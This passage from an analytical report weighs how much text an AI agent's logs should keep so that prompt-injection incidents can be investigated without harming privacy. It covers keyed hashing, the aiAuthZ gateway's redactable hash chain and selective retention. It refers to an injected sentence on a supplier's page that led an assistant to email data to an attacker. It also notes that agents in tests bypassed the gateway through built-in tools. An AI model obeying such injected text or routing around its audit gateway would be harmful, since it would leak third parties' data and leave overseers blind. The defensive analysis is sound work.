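A recipient's address takes up a few bytes. But an investigator needs the text of the page or prompt to find the hidden sentence, and there are good reasons not to keep that text.

The strongest objection to recording more concerns other people's data. A mailbox assistant's prompts contain messages from people who have never used the assistant and may not know it exists. Tool results can also include passwords, medical details and access keys. Because each prompt repeats text from earlier ones, a log of every prompt may contain dozens of copies of the same message. If the sender asks the company to delete the message, the company has to find every copy.

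A trace store also brings together data that a company normally keeps apart. An engineer who debugs the assistant may be able to read salary files in its traces without having access to the personnel system, and an intruder would need to break into only one database. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password, exposing more than a million log entries that included chat history and secret keys. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it. If the logs had contained only token counts and response times, the same mistake would have done much less damage.

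Staff also have reason to worry, because their prompts show what they don't know, how long they take and sometimes their problems at home. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Telling workers that the system will be used does not by itself stop a manager from reading the logs. Employees who expect their logs to be read may switch to unapproved tools, which would leave the company with fewer records than before.

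Slower performance is a weaker objection to recording more. ISO/IEC's draft warns that logging adds cost and can slow a system, but Shah and Kathrotia measured only small delays, as did Dai and colleagues.

Storage costs depend heavily on how the harness saves the text. Suppose an agent makes 100 model calls, its first prompt is 8 kB (about 2,000 tokens) and each later prompt is 8 kB longer. Saving every prompt in full takes

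*8 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 40,400 kB*

or about 40 MB. Saving each new piece of text once, with a list of the pieces in each prompt, takes 800 kB plus the lists. The investigator could still rebuild every prompt, and the company would have one copy of each piece to protect or delete.

The six-month rule does not determine how long to keep this text. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* calls six months a "legal baseline" for retention, but the rule applies to logs required by Article 12, which may not include full prompts. The CNIL, France's data protection regulator, recommended in 2021 that organisations generally keep access logs for six months to a year. It would be hard to use that advice to justify keeping prompts longer, because it was not written for them and they usually reveal more than a record of who opened a file.

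Keeping too little text can also harm privacy. If the assistant had emailed customers' records to the attacker, a company that had not kept the tool call's arguments might not know which customers to warn.

### Hashing the sensitive values

One compromise is to store hashes in place of names, addresses and other sensitive values. An ordinary hash gives little protection to a short value, because anyone who steals the log can hash likely values until one matches. If a company has 5,000 employees, a thief can try every staff address in a fraction of a second. A keyed hash also depends on a secret key, so a thief with only the log cannot test guesses.

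The harness could apply the same keyed hash to every address it finds in the supplier's page and in the email's arguments. The log would then show that the outside address appeared in both. It would not contain the sentence around the address, and the match would fail if the page spelled the address out in words.

### Deleting the text without breaking the chain

Encrypting records preserves more of their content. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent and allows or refuses each tool call. It encrypts messages, tool arguments and results, and adds each decision to a hash chain. An investigator with permission can read the encrypted text for as long as it exists.

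In a chain computed over the text itself, later deletion would look like tampering. aiAuthZ avoids this by computing each row's hash from the previous hash, the sequence number and fields such as the decision and a digest (a hash) of the content. When the retention period ends, it blanks the encrypted text, marks the row as redacted and records the redaction in the chain. The row for the second email might change like this:

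| Part of the row | Before redaction | After redaction | Does the row's hash cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Decision | Allowed | Allowed | Yes |
| Digest of the content | Present | Present | Yes |
| Encrypted recipient and body | Present | Blank | No |

The chain still verifies because none of the hashed fields has changed. If someone later produces a copy of the email, an investigator can check it against the digest. Without a copy, the investigator can show that the gateway allowed an email at a certain time under the buyer's identity, but not what it contained.

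Kodathala describes the deleted text as unrecoverable, which may be too strong. The gateway uses an ordinary, unkeyed hash for the content of users' messages. If its other digests are also unkeyed, someone could recover short or predictable text by guessing. Some personal data may also be outside the encrypted fields. The gateway records a reason for each decision, and one example contains the path of the file the agent tried to open, so a patient's name in a path could survive redaction. Backups made before the redaction could also still be decrypted, because the gateway uses one master key for all encrypted fields and keeps using it afterward.

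All 58 of Kodathala's software tests, which cover edits, deletions and redaction, passed. The reported delay of at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision is harder to interpret because it supposedly includes two encrypted database writes. Many disks take longer than that to confirm a single write, so the system may not be waiting for confirmation, and a crash might erase records of recent decisions, as it did in Shaw's tests.

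Kodathala acknowledges other limits of the design. As with other hash chains, no one can detect a full rewrite of the log without an outside copy of the latest hash. The gateway also has a copy of each user's signing key, so it could forge a user's message, and its records would not convince someone who distrusts the operator. In tests with two agent programs, the model performed the sensitive action with the program's built-in tools and never contacted the gateway. Unless a company switches those tools off, its log will have gaps.

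### Keeping less from the start

A company can also keep the full text of only some requests. ISO/IEC's draft allows this kind of adjustment, such as more frequent logging during a cyberattack. For prompt injection, starting after an alert would be too late, because the agent has already read the page containing the injected instructions. The harness would have to hold the text of every request briefly, then keep it longer if the agent read outside material and then did something consequential, such as emailing a new address.

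This would preserve a record of the supplier attack even if no detector recognised it. Preserving a record of the delayed version would also require following Shah and Kathrotia's rule of keeping the text a memory entry came from while that entry is live.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that independent records store only the fields needed to check a stated claim, with limits on access and retention. For their March claim, an auditor could compare recipients with grants without reading anyone's messages. But somebody has to choose the claim in advance, and the company in the supplier example did not know it would need the text of a web page.

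The table shows what an investigator of the supplier attack could do under each approach.

| What the company kept | Show that the email broke a rule on recipients | Find the hidden sentence | Rerun the request without the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed hashes of addresses | Yes, by hashing the permitted addresses with the key | No, but matching hashes point to the page | Only if a copy of the page survives elsewhere |
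| Encrypted full text | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the same model is still available |
| aiAuthZ's log after redaction | No, unless a copy of the email survives | No, but the digest can confirm a surviving copy | Only with surviving copies of the inputs |
| Full text of selected requests | Yes, if the company selected this one | Yes, if the company selected this one | Yes, if the company selected this one and the model is available |
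| Fields needed for the rule | Yes | No | No |

Deleting the text also weakens the company's position in a dispute, because the company would lose much of what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call grey-box access and would know little more than an outside regulator.

For an assistant like the buyer's, the best compromise is probably a combination of these methods. The company could keep recipients, approvals and decisions for at least six months. It could encrypt the full text and delete most of it after a few weeks, keeping text that led to a memory entry still in use or to an email to a new outside address. It would also need to suspend scheduled deletion as soon as anyone reported a suspicious email, since the page that explains the email might be due for deletion the next day.
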